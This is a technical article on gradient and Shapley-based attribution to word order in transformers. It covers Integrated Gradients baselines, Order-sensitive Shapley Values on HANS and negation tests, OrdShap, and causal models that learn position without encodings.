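# Gradient-based attribution to positional embeddings and the choice of baseline in Integrated Gradients

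## How transformers encode word order and how gradient attribution assigns credit

Attribution methods score how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to one of its outputs. Gradient-based methods compute these scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes. They became popular for image classifiers, and researchers later applied them to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Many transformers receive each word as the sum of two vectors, one for the word and one for its position. A gradient method can therefore score the word and its position separately, though it is much less clear whether the position score is meaningful.

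The sentences "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors" contain the same words, so if a model's predictions for them differ, word order must be the cause. Can a gradient method show that word order decided the prediction?

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. For example, "The lawyers visited the doctors" does not follow from "The doctors visited the lawyers". Lu and Datta's *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) uses this pair to illustrate HANS, a test set from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, on a standard inference dataset. It scored well on that dataset but 0% on HANS sentences with subject and object swapped, because it always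 answered that the second sentence followed. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in which shared words went together with entailment, which supported this answer, and only 261 that went the other way.

That result is from 2019 and is no guide to current models, but it shows that an attribution method has to handle models that have information without using it. BERT had access to word order through its position embeddings, yet it still answered as if order did not matter.

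### Why attention alone cannot see order

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector of learned numbers, the token embedding $w_i$, where $i$ is the token's place in the sequence. The embedding of "doctors" is the same wherever it appears. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, in which each embedding has 512 numbers.

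The vectors then pass through layers of self-attention, the operation that lets each place draw information from the others. From the vector at place $i$ a layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplying with three learned matrices. The output at place $i$ is a weighted sum of all the values:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

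where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The place numbers $i$ and $j$ are only labels in this formula. If the vectors contain nothing about position, neither do the weights, and a sum comes out the same whatever the order of its terms. "Doctors" therefore draws on the same five embeddings, with the same weights, in both sentences, and it leaves the layer with the same vector. The remaining parts of the layer treat each place separately, so the next layer receives the same vectors in a different order and the argument repeats all the way up. A classifier that averages the final vectors has to give both sentences the same answer.

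This property is called permutation equivariance. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves that a whole transformer without position information has this property, and concludes that such a model cannot solve any task where order matters. The proof covers attention in which every position can attend to every other.

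Models that generate text usually have a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. In the example pair, "doctors" can draw only on "The" and itself when it is the second word, but on the whole sentence when it is the fifth. A full stop at the end can attend to all five words in either order, so it gets the same vector in both cases after one masked layer. In a second layer, it draws on word vectors that already differ.

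Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small masked transformers with no position encoding on tasks that need order, such as reversing a string of digits. They report test accuracy above 90% unless they note otherwise. They also measured how often a position's vector was more similar to that of a nearer earlier position than to that of a farther one. The rate was about 50% at the token embeddings, as expected by chance, but above 80% after one layer in most configurations, even in untrained networks. Order therefore affects the output of these models, but they have no position vector at the input that an attribution method could credit.

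### Position embeddings

BERT has no causal mask, so it needs some other device to tell it about order. Any such device is a position encoding. The kind that matters most here is the position embedding, a vector $p_i$ that stands for place $i$ and that the model adds to the token embedding:

$$e_i = w_i + p_i$$

The layers above receive only the sum $e_i$. With positions numbered from zero, "doctors" is represented as $w_{\text{doctors}} + p_1$ in the first sentence and $w_{\text{doctors}} + p_4$ in the reversed one, so attention can distinguish the two word orders.

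Vaswani and colleagues filled these vectors with sines and cosines of different frequencies. With $d$ for the length of the vector, and $k$ running from 0 to $d/2-1$ over pairs of coordinates,

$$p_{i,2k} = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2k/d}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2k+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2k/d}}\right)$$

The pair with $k=0$ changes quickly, from (0, 1) at place 0 to about (0.84, 0.54) at place 1 and about (0.91, −0.42) at place 2. The slowest pair takes roughly 60,000 places to complete a cycle. Moving $n$ places along the sequence rotates each pair by a fixed angle, so $p_{i+n}$ is a linear function of $p_i$ for any fixed $n$. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would make it easy for the model to attend by relative position.

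They also tried learned position embeddings, which are stored in a table with one vector per position that the model adjusts during training like any other parameter. The results were nearly identical. BERT and the early GPT models use learned embeddings, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes.

Other models encode position inside attention instead of adding a position vector to the input. Rotary encodings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Attention biases add a number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens.

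### Saliency and gradient times input

Let $F$ be the single number to explain, such as the model's score for "the second sentence follows". The gradient $\partial F/\partial e_i$ is a vector with the same number of entries as $e_i$, and each one measures how fast $F$ changes as the matching entry of $e_i$ increases slightly.

Saliency is the size of this gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps for image classifiers by analogy with linear models, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to one particular image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For text, *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) takes the Euclidean length of the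 gradient vector at each token to get one score per token. The score has no sign, and it measures how sensitive the output is to changes at that token rather than how much the token contributed.

Gradient times input tries to measure contribution. It is the dot product

$$e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input became zero. The estimate extends the tangent at the actual input to zero, so it is exact if $F$ is linear between those two points and can be badly wrong if $F$ curves.

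Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example where both methods fail. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so saliency and gradient times input are both zero, even though moving from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Trained networks have many such flat regions, for instance wherever a probability is already close to 1.

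### Integrated Gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to look at the gradient in more than one place. Integrated Gradients (IG) starts from a reference input $e'$, the baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual input $e$, and averages the gradient along the way. With $G_i$ for the averaged gradient at place $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot G_i, \qquad G_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

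At $\alpha=0$ the model receives the baseline, and at $\alpha=1$ it receives the actual input. On the flat function above, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is correct.

Nobody can usually solve this integral exactly for a real network, so in practice a sum over $m$ steps replaces it:

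$$G_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. For a translation model they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear.

The scores have a property called completeness: they add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

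$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(e) - F(e')$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, $F$ changes along the line at the rate $\sum_i (e_i - e_i') \cdot \partial F/\partial e_i$. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in $F$, and integrating it term by term gives the IG scores, so the scores add up to the total change. Completeness also gives a quick numerical test. If the total of the computed scores is far from the true change in output, the difference (the completeness gap) shows that the sum approximating the integral needs more steps.

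Completeness depends on how each token's vector of coordinate scores is reduced to a single score. Summing the coordinates, as the dot product does, preserves completeness. Ferrando and colleagues instead take the vector's length or the mean of its absolute values, then rescale the scores to sum to 1 across tokens. The results work for ranking tokens, but they lose their signs and no longer add up to a change in the output.

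### A product of two numbers

For example, the function $F(a,b) = ab$ has an output of 6 at $a=2$, $b=3$. Its gradient is $b$ with respect to $a$ and $a$ with respect to $b$, so saliency gives 3 to $a$ and 2 to $b$. Gradient times input gives 6 to each, which adds up to 12, twice the output.

From the baseline (0, 0), IG follows the path $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. Along it the gradient for $a$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives 3. The gradient for $b$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance 3 also gives 3. The attributions sum to 6, as completeness requires. The 20-step sum gives each input 3.15 instead, a completeness gap of 0.3, or 5%. With 300 steps the gap falls to 0.02.

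If the baseline moves to (1, 0), the output there is still 0, so the attributions still sum to 6. The path is now $(1+\alpha,\, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $a$ still averages 1.5, but $a$ changes by only 1, so it receives 1.5. The gradient for $b$ is $1+\alpha$, which also averages 1.5, and $b$ changes by 3, so it receives 4.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method has a rule for products that gives the same numbers and makes it easier to see where they come from. From (1, 0), raising $b$ to 3 while $a$ stays at 1 increases the product by 3, and the rule assigns all of that to $b$. The other 3 appears only when both inputs change, and the rule splits it evenly. From (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the product at 0, so the rule splits the whole 6 evenly.

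Other baselines with the same output divide the 6 in other ways:

| Baseline $(a', b')$ | Output at baseline | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All four rows have the same function, input and total. Completeness holds in each, so we can't use it to decide which row to believe. We also can't decide by checking that the output at the baseline is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise.

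Transformers contain many products. For example, the first-layer attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ multiplies $w_i + p_i$ by $w_j + p_j$, with a learned matrix in between. Expanding this product gives four terms, two of which multiply a token embedding by a position embedding. Credit for those two terms has to be split between the embeddings, and the split depends partly on the baseline.

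### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues defend IG with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have. They chose axioms because they could not find an experiment that showed whether an attribution that looked wrong was due to the model, the method, or the unnatural inputs that the test created.

The axioms include completeness and sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero score. The flat function above shows that plain gradients violate this axiom. IG satisfies it because, by completeness, the only feature that differs must receive the entire change in output. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

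Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive equal attributions if their outputs are equal on every possible input vector, including vectors no sentence could produce, however different the networks are inside. Gradients satisfy this axiom because they depend only on the function, and IG satisfies it because it is computed from gradients. DeepLIFT does not satisfy it, and neither does layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers, using fixed rules to divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that compute the same function but receive different attributions under each of these methods.

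IG follows a straight line, but any smooth path from baseline to input gives scores that satisfy these axioms. On $ab$ from (0, 0), for example, a path that raises $a$ first and $b$ afterwards gives 0 to $a$ and 6 to $b$. The reason to choose the straight line is symmetry. Among methods that follow one path, IG is the only one that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles, equal values and equal baseline values. Requiring symmetry therefore determines the path but not the baseline, since IG satisfies the axioms with every baseline in the table.

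### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can satisfy all of these axioms and still mislead readers about the model, in which case it lacks faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

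They have an imaginary example that I think of as decisive for keeping the two apart.

An explanation system could colour random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking colouring and would make better decisions, yet they would learn nothing from the colours about how the model works. Showing that an explanation helps users therefore does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness directly, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

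They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and a single counterexample proves little about whether a method is good enough for a given model and task. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because these proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

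A plausible attribution to word order can easily be mistaken for a faithful one. Readers of English know that order decides who visited whom, so a high score for position in the doctors and lawyers example looks right before anyone has checked the model. That score would probably be wrong for the BERT that McCoy and colleagues tested, which gave the same answer to every swapped pair.

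## What it means for a position to matter to a prediction

A position can matter to a prediction in several senses. The prediction may depend only on a token being present, wherever it appears. It may depend on the token's absolute position, such as a name being the first word, or on its order relative to other tokens, as when "not" comes just before "bad". Or it may depend on the position embedding $p_i$.

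Presence, absolute position and relative order are properties of a sequence, so editing the input and comparing the outputs tests their effect in any model. The position embedding is a component that only some models have. A gradient with respect to $p_i$ scores that component, but people usually want to know how the sequence's properties affect the prediction.

Lu and Datta built three small tasks that pull presence, absolute position and relative order apart. Each input is a row of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200, and the model has to decide whether the row begins with a duplicate, has an adjacent duplicate anywhere, or has any duplicate at all. The sequence 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 meets all three conditions. Small edits to it do not:

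| Sequence | Begins with a duplicate | Has an adjacent duplicate | Has any duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 1 1 3 4 5 6 7 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 2 1 3 4 5 6 7 | no | no | yes |
| 1 8 2 3 4 5 6 7 | no | no | no |

In every task, the answer "yes" for 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 requires both 1s. Absolute position matters only for "begins with a duplicate", and order is irrelevant for "any duplicate". For each task, Lu and Datta trained five transformers with two attention layers and five LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. All of them reached at least 98% test accuracy, so they had very probably learned the rules as stated. A good explanation of the "yes" should therefore differ between the tasks.

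### Shapley values miss the difference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a model, researchers treat the $n$ features of an input as players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values and something else replaces the rest. Start with every feature removed, restore them one at a time in some order $r$, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ comes back. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of that change over all $n!$ possible orders of restoring:

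$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r} \big[v(B_r\cup\{i\}) - v(B_r)\big]$$

where $B_r$ is the set of features that are already back when the turn of $i$ comes. (The order $r$ is an order in which to restore features, and has nothing to do with the order of the tokens.)

In this experiment, removing a symbol means replacing it with a random one from the vocabulary. Suppose the task is "begins with a duplicate" and a perfect model outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. With both opening 1s in place, the output is 1, but if a random symbol replaces either of them, the first two symbols match only once in 200 draws. Nearly all of the credit therefore goes to whichever opening 1 is restored second. Each is restored second half the time, so each gets about 0.5. The other six symbols get no credit.

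The calculation for "adjacent duplicate" and "any duplicate" is the same, apart from the occasional chance match among the random symbols. Lu and Datta found identical Shapley values across the three tasks in their trained models. The procedure swaps symbols in and out but never moves one, so both 1s are always in the first two places when they are present, which makes the three rules nearly indistinguishable.

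### Order-sensitive Shapley Values

Their remedy, Order-sensitive Shapley Values, represents each token by an occurrence feature $x_i$ (its presence) and an order feature $z_i$ (its position). A sequence of $n$ tokens is then a game with $2n$ players. Each feature's score is its Shapley value in that game, an average over all $(2n)!$ orders in which the features can be restored. Removing an occurrence feature replaces the token, as before. Tokens whose order features are removed are randomly shuffled among their positions. The method inherits completeness, so the $2n$ scores add up to the output on the actual sequence minus the average output on random tokens in random order.

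There are two ways to shuffle the tokens. Under the absolute intervention, every token that keeps its order feature stays in its original position. For example, keeping the order features of a and b in the sequence (a, b, c, d) allows two sequences, (a, b, c, d) and (a, b, d, c).

Under the relative intervention, the tokens that keep their order features can shift along the sequence together, keeping both their order and their spacing. If a and b are again the tokens kept, there are six possible sequences: (a, b, c, d), (a, b, d, c), (c, a, b, d), (d, a, b, c), (c, d, a, b) and (d, c, a, b). If a and c are kept instead, c is always two places after a. The relative intervention is therefore stricter than only requiring one word to come somewhere before another.

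A two-word example shows what size of score to expect. Imagine a classifier that outputs 1 for exactly "not bad" and 0 for everything else, and compare it with one that outputs 1 whenever both words are present in either order. Assume that replacing a word always brings the output to 0. By the definitions, each word then gets these scores:

| Classifier | Intervention | Occurrence score per word | Order score per word |
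|---|---|---|---|
| Both words, any order | either | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly "not bad" | absolute | 0.458 | 0.042 |
| Exactly "not bad" | relative | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The order scores in the second row are tiny, even though swapping the words completely destroys the output. If one of two words stays in place, only one position is left for the other, so the absolute intervention disturbs the order only when both order features are missing, and then only half the time. Under the relative intervention, a single kept word can still move, so the order is fixed only when both order features are present.

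The scores are therefore safer for comparing models on the same sentences, and it would be a mistake to read them as percentages, as in "order explains 8% of this prediction". The balance between occurrence and order scores also changes with sequence length. Lu and Datta consider an extreme model that gives one constant output whenever any order feature is missing, and show that its occurrence scores become negligible next to its order scores for long sequences.

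On the three duplicate tasks, the absolute scores are high for the order features of the two 1s in "begins with a duplicate" and "adjacent duplicate", and zero for all order features in "any duplicate". The relative scores differ between the first two tasks. For "adjacent duplicate", they are similar to the absolute scores, because two neighbouring 1s still count when they shift together. For "begins with a duplicate", they are spread evenly over all eight order features, because freeing almost any feature lets the 1s move away from the front. A gap between absolute and relative scores is a sign that a model relies on absolute position. Gradient methods applied to the position embeddings did much worse on these tasks.

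Scoring order features as well as occurrence features takes more computation. Eight tokens have 256 subsets of occurrence features but 65,536 subsets of occurrence and order features together, and every extra token multiplies the larger number by four. Researchers therefore use sampling instead of enumerating every subset. Lu and Datta needed about 2,300 to 2,500 model evaluations per sequence this way, against about 330 for ordinary Shapley values. They reduced the computation by scoring a group of similar sentences at once, which took about five minutes per HANS sentence template.

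### BERT on swapped sentences

HANS is the test set in which BERT accepted "The lawyers visited the doctors" as following from "The doctors visited the lawyers". Lu and Datta applied their scores to the original BERT and to two versions that other researchers had designed to do better. One was also trained on sentence pairs in which the second sentence inverts the first, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The other was trained further on examples that a simple model with no access to word order could not learn.

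The output being explained was the probability that the second sentence follows from the first minus the probability that it does not. The score sums in the table come from HANS sentence pairs where the second does not follow, so positive scores indicate a push towards the wrong answer.

| Model | Sum of occurrence scores | Sum of order scores | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on HANS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
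| Original BERT | 1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Trained on inverted pairs | 0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Trained on hard examples | 0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

The original model's 58% is only slightly better than the roughly 50% it would get by always answering that the second sentence follows, because it does follow in half of the HANS templates. When it does not follow, the order scores have the right sign, but the occurrence scores outweigh them.

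Training on inverted pairs raised the model's accuracy but hardly changed its order scores. Instead, shared words now contribute less towards a prediction of "follows". If that is the only change, the model should start rejecting sentence pairs that it ought to accept. On HANS*, where the second sentence is an exact copy of the first and the answer is therefore always "follows", the model scored only 64%, while the model trained on hard examples scored 94%. (The original model's 100% is weak evidence, since a model that always answers "follows" would get the same score.) Ordinary Shapley values did not reveal this difference, as they were identical for the two improved models on sentences with swapped nouns.

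I would not make too much of the model trained on hard examples, though.

Its order sum went from −0.60 to −0.69 while its occurrence sum fell by 0.64, so nearly nine-tenths of the change still comes from which words are present. On templates where the second sentence does follow, the order sums were −0.37 for the original model, −0.09 for the model trained on inverted pairs and −0.22 for the one trained on hard examples. Lu and Datta judge the model trained on hard examples to be the less order-sensitive of the two improved models on these templates. The evidence against the model trained on inverted pairs is stronger than the evidence that the model trained on hard examples learned word order properly.

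### Negation

Sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, can often be done from single words, so Lu and Datta looked at negation, where word order should matter. They generated 3,072 sentences like "The movie is not good." and tested BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT, and two models with different pretraining, RoBERTa and StructBERT. StructBERT was designed to be sensitive to word order. All four models got at least 99% of the sentences right.

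The order scores for "not bad" were high in every model. Those for "not good" were smaller, and close to zero in BERT and DistilBERT. Lu and Datta attribute the difference to "not" having a negative tone of its own. A model can get "not good" right by adding up the tones of its two words, but this fails for "not bad", where two negative words have to produce a positive answer.

If BERT and DistilBERT make the same prediction whether "not" comes before or after "good", then adding a "not" just after "good" that doesn't negate it should cause errors. Lu and Datta tested this by appending phrases, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie". On positive sentences, the accuracy of both models dropped from 100% to 85%, while RoBERTa and StructBERT stayed at 100%.

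Two controls used the same words. With a comma before the phrase, DistilBERT was back to 96% and BERT to 99%. With the phrase at the start of the sentence, they reached 99% and 100%. The mere presence of "not" therefore isn't the problem. Calling BERT "insensitive to order" would be too coarse, because it does respond to where "not" stands, and moving "not" away from the adjective restores the right answer. BERT does poorly at distinguishing "not" just before "good" from "not" just after it.

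### Subject and verb

The agreement experiments used language models that fill in a missing word, without training them further. In "the surgeons that the chef owes ___ short", the model should prefer "are" to "is" even though the singular "chef" is closer to the gap. In "the surgeons that owe the chef ___ short", the distracting noun is right next to the gap.

Order scores were higher here than in the classification tasks, which makes sense for a question about grammar. The word "that" mattered for its position rather than its presence, apparently because it marks where the inner clause begins. In sentences of the second kind ("that owe the chef"), the subject's absolute order score exceeded its relative score by 0.09 to 0.12 in all four models. In sentences of the first kind, the difference ranged from −0.05 to 0.04.

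A gap of that kind suggests that the models use the fact that the subject is the second word of the sentence. Lu and Datta tested this by putting a single symbol, such as a full stop, in front of the sentence, which moves everything along by one place. They tried 23 such symbols:

| Model | "that owe the chef": before | after | "that the chef owes": before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92% | 79% | 91% | 86% |
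| BERT base | 99% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| BERT large | 96% | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| RoBERTa | 72% | 64% | 71% | 71% |

A stray symbol at the front could also hurt performance simply by being odd. But both kinds of sentence have the same symbol, and three of the four models lose no performance on one kind, so absolute position is the more likely explanation.

### Are shuffled sentences fair inputs?

One objection to all of these scores is that the method computes them from the model's responses to thousands of sentences nobody would write, such as "film the good very is". A model trained only on ordinary text may not behave sensibly on these inputs, so it may look sensitive to word order when it is only reacting to gibberish.

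Lu and Datta accept that nearly all reordered sentences fall outside the data a model was trained on. They shuffle anyway because they want to explain the model rather than the data, and we can only tell which patterns a model relies on by separating those that usually occur together.

A shuffled sentence is unusual, but it is still a valid input. Each place has one real token and its own position embedding, and typing the words in that order would give the model exactly those vectors. The scores therefore don't rest on vectors that no text could produce. The model's behaviour on word salad may still be a poor guide to its behaviour on English, and the follow-up tests are better evidence on that question. One test sentence, "The movie is good not gonna lie", is perfectly readable, and the scores had predicted which models would get it wrong.

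### OrdShap

Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, took a different route to the same goal. Instead of asking whether a token matters for being where it is, they ask how much it would contribute at each place in the sequence. Let $v(S,\sigma)$ be the average output after rearranging the sequence into the order $\sigma$ and masking every item outside the set $S$. The contribution of item $i$ at place $\ell$ is then

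$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \sum_{S \ni i}\;\; \sum_{\sigma:\ i \text{ at place } \ell} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n-1)!\;n!}\,\big[v(S,\sigma) - v(S\setminus\{i\},\sigma)\big]$$

This is the Shapley value of the item when it is at place $\ell$ and the others are in random order. These values form a matrix with a row for every item and a column for every place. An item's value importance is the average of its row. Its position importance is the slope of the line that best fits the row, so it is positive if the item contributes more when it comes later.

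Their illustration is a game of drawing items from a pile, in which any item drawn before the bag is lost. After the bag, a hat is worth 3 and a left and right glove together are worth 2. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove is worth 0, because the hats came before the bag and the gloves don't make a pair. With the order fixed, no item can contribute anything, so all the ordinary Shapley values are 0.

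If a hat is fixed at place $\ell$ and the other items are shuffled, the bag is equally likely to be at any of the other five places, so it comes before the hat with probability $(\ell-1)/5$. In half of the cases, the bag is already unmasked when the hat is unmasked. The hat's contribution is therefore $3 \times \tfrac12 \times (\ell-1)/5 = 0.3(\ell-1)$. By the same reasoning, a bag at place $\ell$ contributes $0.9(6-\ell)$, because there are three hats and the bag makes this kind of contribution for each one that comes after it.

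| Item | Place 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each right glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hats do better late and the bag does better early, as they should. (In their discussion of the example, Hill and colleagues attach the strongly negative slope to the hats, but by their own formula it belongs to the bag.)

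The value importances add up to 4.5, the average output for these six items over all possible orders, while the output for the order actually drawn is 0. Value importance therefore describes what the items would contribute in a random order, and it can be large even when the actual sequence has an output of 0. Order-sensitive Shapley Values add up to the output on the actual sequence, measured from their baseline. This difference matters when explaining a particular prediction.

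The slope has a blind spot too, which the duplicate tasks make visible. If masked symbols never count as duplicates and the output is 1 for yes, the definitions give each 1 in the sequence 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 these values:

| Task | Value importance of each 1 | Position importance of each 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with a duplicate | 0.018 | −0.010 |
| Has an adjacent duplicate | 0.125 | 0 |
| Has any duplicate | 0.5 | 0 |

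For "adjacent duplicate", a 1 in the middle has two neighbours and a 1 at either end has only one. The row for 1 in the matrix is therefore slightly lower at both ends, and a line fitted to that row is flat. Position importance is therefore zero, even though the task depends entirely on relative order. The order does cut value importance from 0.5 to 0.125, but a reader wouldn't guess this from 0.125 alone. Position importance is informative when an item's contribution rises or falls along the sequence, but it can completely miss relationships between neighbours.

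### Tests of OrdShap

Hill and colleagues first tried the method on 200 random sequences of ten tokens with known contributions. At position $i$, token A adds $0.1i^2 + 2$ to the output and B adds $0.1i^2$. C adds 2 at every position, and D adds nothing. Three more tokens subtract what A, B and C add. A second version of the model passes the total through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

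An ordinary score can't separate these tokens. B adds 1.6 at place 4 and 2.5 at place 5, so near the middle of the sequence it looks just like C. For the plain sum, the definitions give B a value importance of 3.85 and a slope of 1.1, while C has a value importance of 2 and a slope of 0. In both versions, OrdShap separated all seven tokens and the existing methods did not. But each token adds its amount regardless of its neighbours, so the test covers only absolute position.

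The tests on real data used intensive-care records from two American databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, where each record is a sequence of lab tests, drugs and infusions. Four BERT models predicted whether the patient would die or whether the stay would last at least three days. A fifth model, DistilBERT, classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, with each review treated as a sequence of whole sentences.

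To check position importance, they moved items with positive scores to the end and items with negative scores to the beginning, a few at a time, and recorded the model's probability for its original answer. If the scores are right, it should rise. The numbers are areas under the resulting curves:

| Model | OrdShap | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 |
| eICU, mortality | 0.963 | 0.792 |
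| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 0.883 | 0.874 |

The eICU gaps are large compared with standard errors of about 0.02 or less. The IMDB gap is about one standard error, and Hill and colleagues conclude that sentence order hardly matters to that model. The comparison was rather one-sided, however, because none of the other methods produces a score meant to indicate which way to move an item.

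OrdShap's value importance stood out less. Hill and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring items, shuffled them, and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. OrdShap ranked first on all five models, but its lead was at most 0.007, and the standard errors were 0.01 or more. When they masked the highest-scoring items instead, OrdShap ranked first on the four hospital models and second on IMDB.

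One of the other methods was Integrated Gradients (IG), which scored lower. Hill and colleagues computed one IG score per token, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline and the order fixed. They did not use IG to score position embeddings, so its lower scores are not evidence about how IG handles them.

Lu and Datta published separate occurrence and order scores three years before OrdShap. The *OrdShap* paper does not cite their work, and describes OrdShap as the first known method to separate the effect of a feature's value from that of its position. OrdShap's new contribution seems to be the place-by-place matrix and the direction that comes with it.

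OrdShap also requires a lot of computation. An exact calculation for ten items would cover 10! orders and $2^{10}$ subsets, or about 3.7 billion combinations. With sampling, the full matrix took between 9 and 41 minutes per input on average, depending on the model. A faster method that produces only the two summaries took 5 to 55 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds or less for IG.

### Order without a position embedding

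Both methods move tokens, so they don't depend on how a model receives information about order. This matters because a position embedding is often not the only source of that information. In a language model with a causal mask, the mask also provides it.

The clearest evidence is in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022), which compared four language models of 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in their position encoding. The comparison used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The model with learned position embeddings reached 13.05, and the one with no position encoding reached 13.10. The best model, which used attention biases, reached 12.51.

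Next they trained a small classifier to predict a token's absolute position from the internal vectors of the model without encodings. As expected, it could not do this at the input. It could after four layers, and by the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with learned embeddings. The classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses position, so they also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11.

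The causal mask makes this possible. When Haviv and colleagues trained BERT-style models, which have no causal mask, the perplexity was 4.06 with learned position embeddings and 147.18 without any positional encoding.

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, traces this finding to language models that he and colleagues trained in 2019, and complains that later papers keep rediscovering it. He also notes that a model with a single masked layer still needs an encoding, because the output at the last position depends on the order of earlier tokens only from the second layer on.

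Haviv and colleagues suspect that the models count how many tokens come before each position. A simple way to do this would be to average over all the tokens that a position can attend to. If the first token is unlike all the others, its share of the average at position $i$ is $1/i$, which identifies the position. *LEDiT* (2025) develops a related idea for image generation. Under certain assumptions, the variance of causal attention's output depends on position, so the variance can stand in for position.

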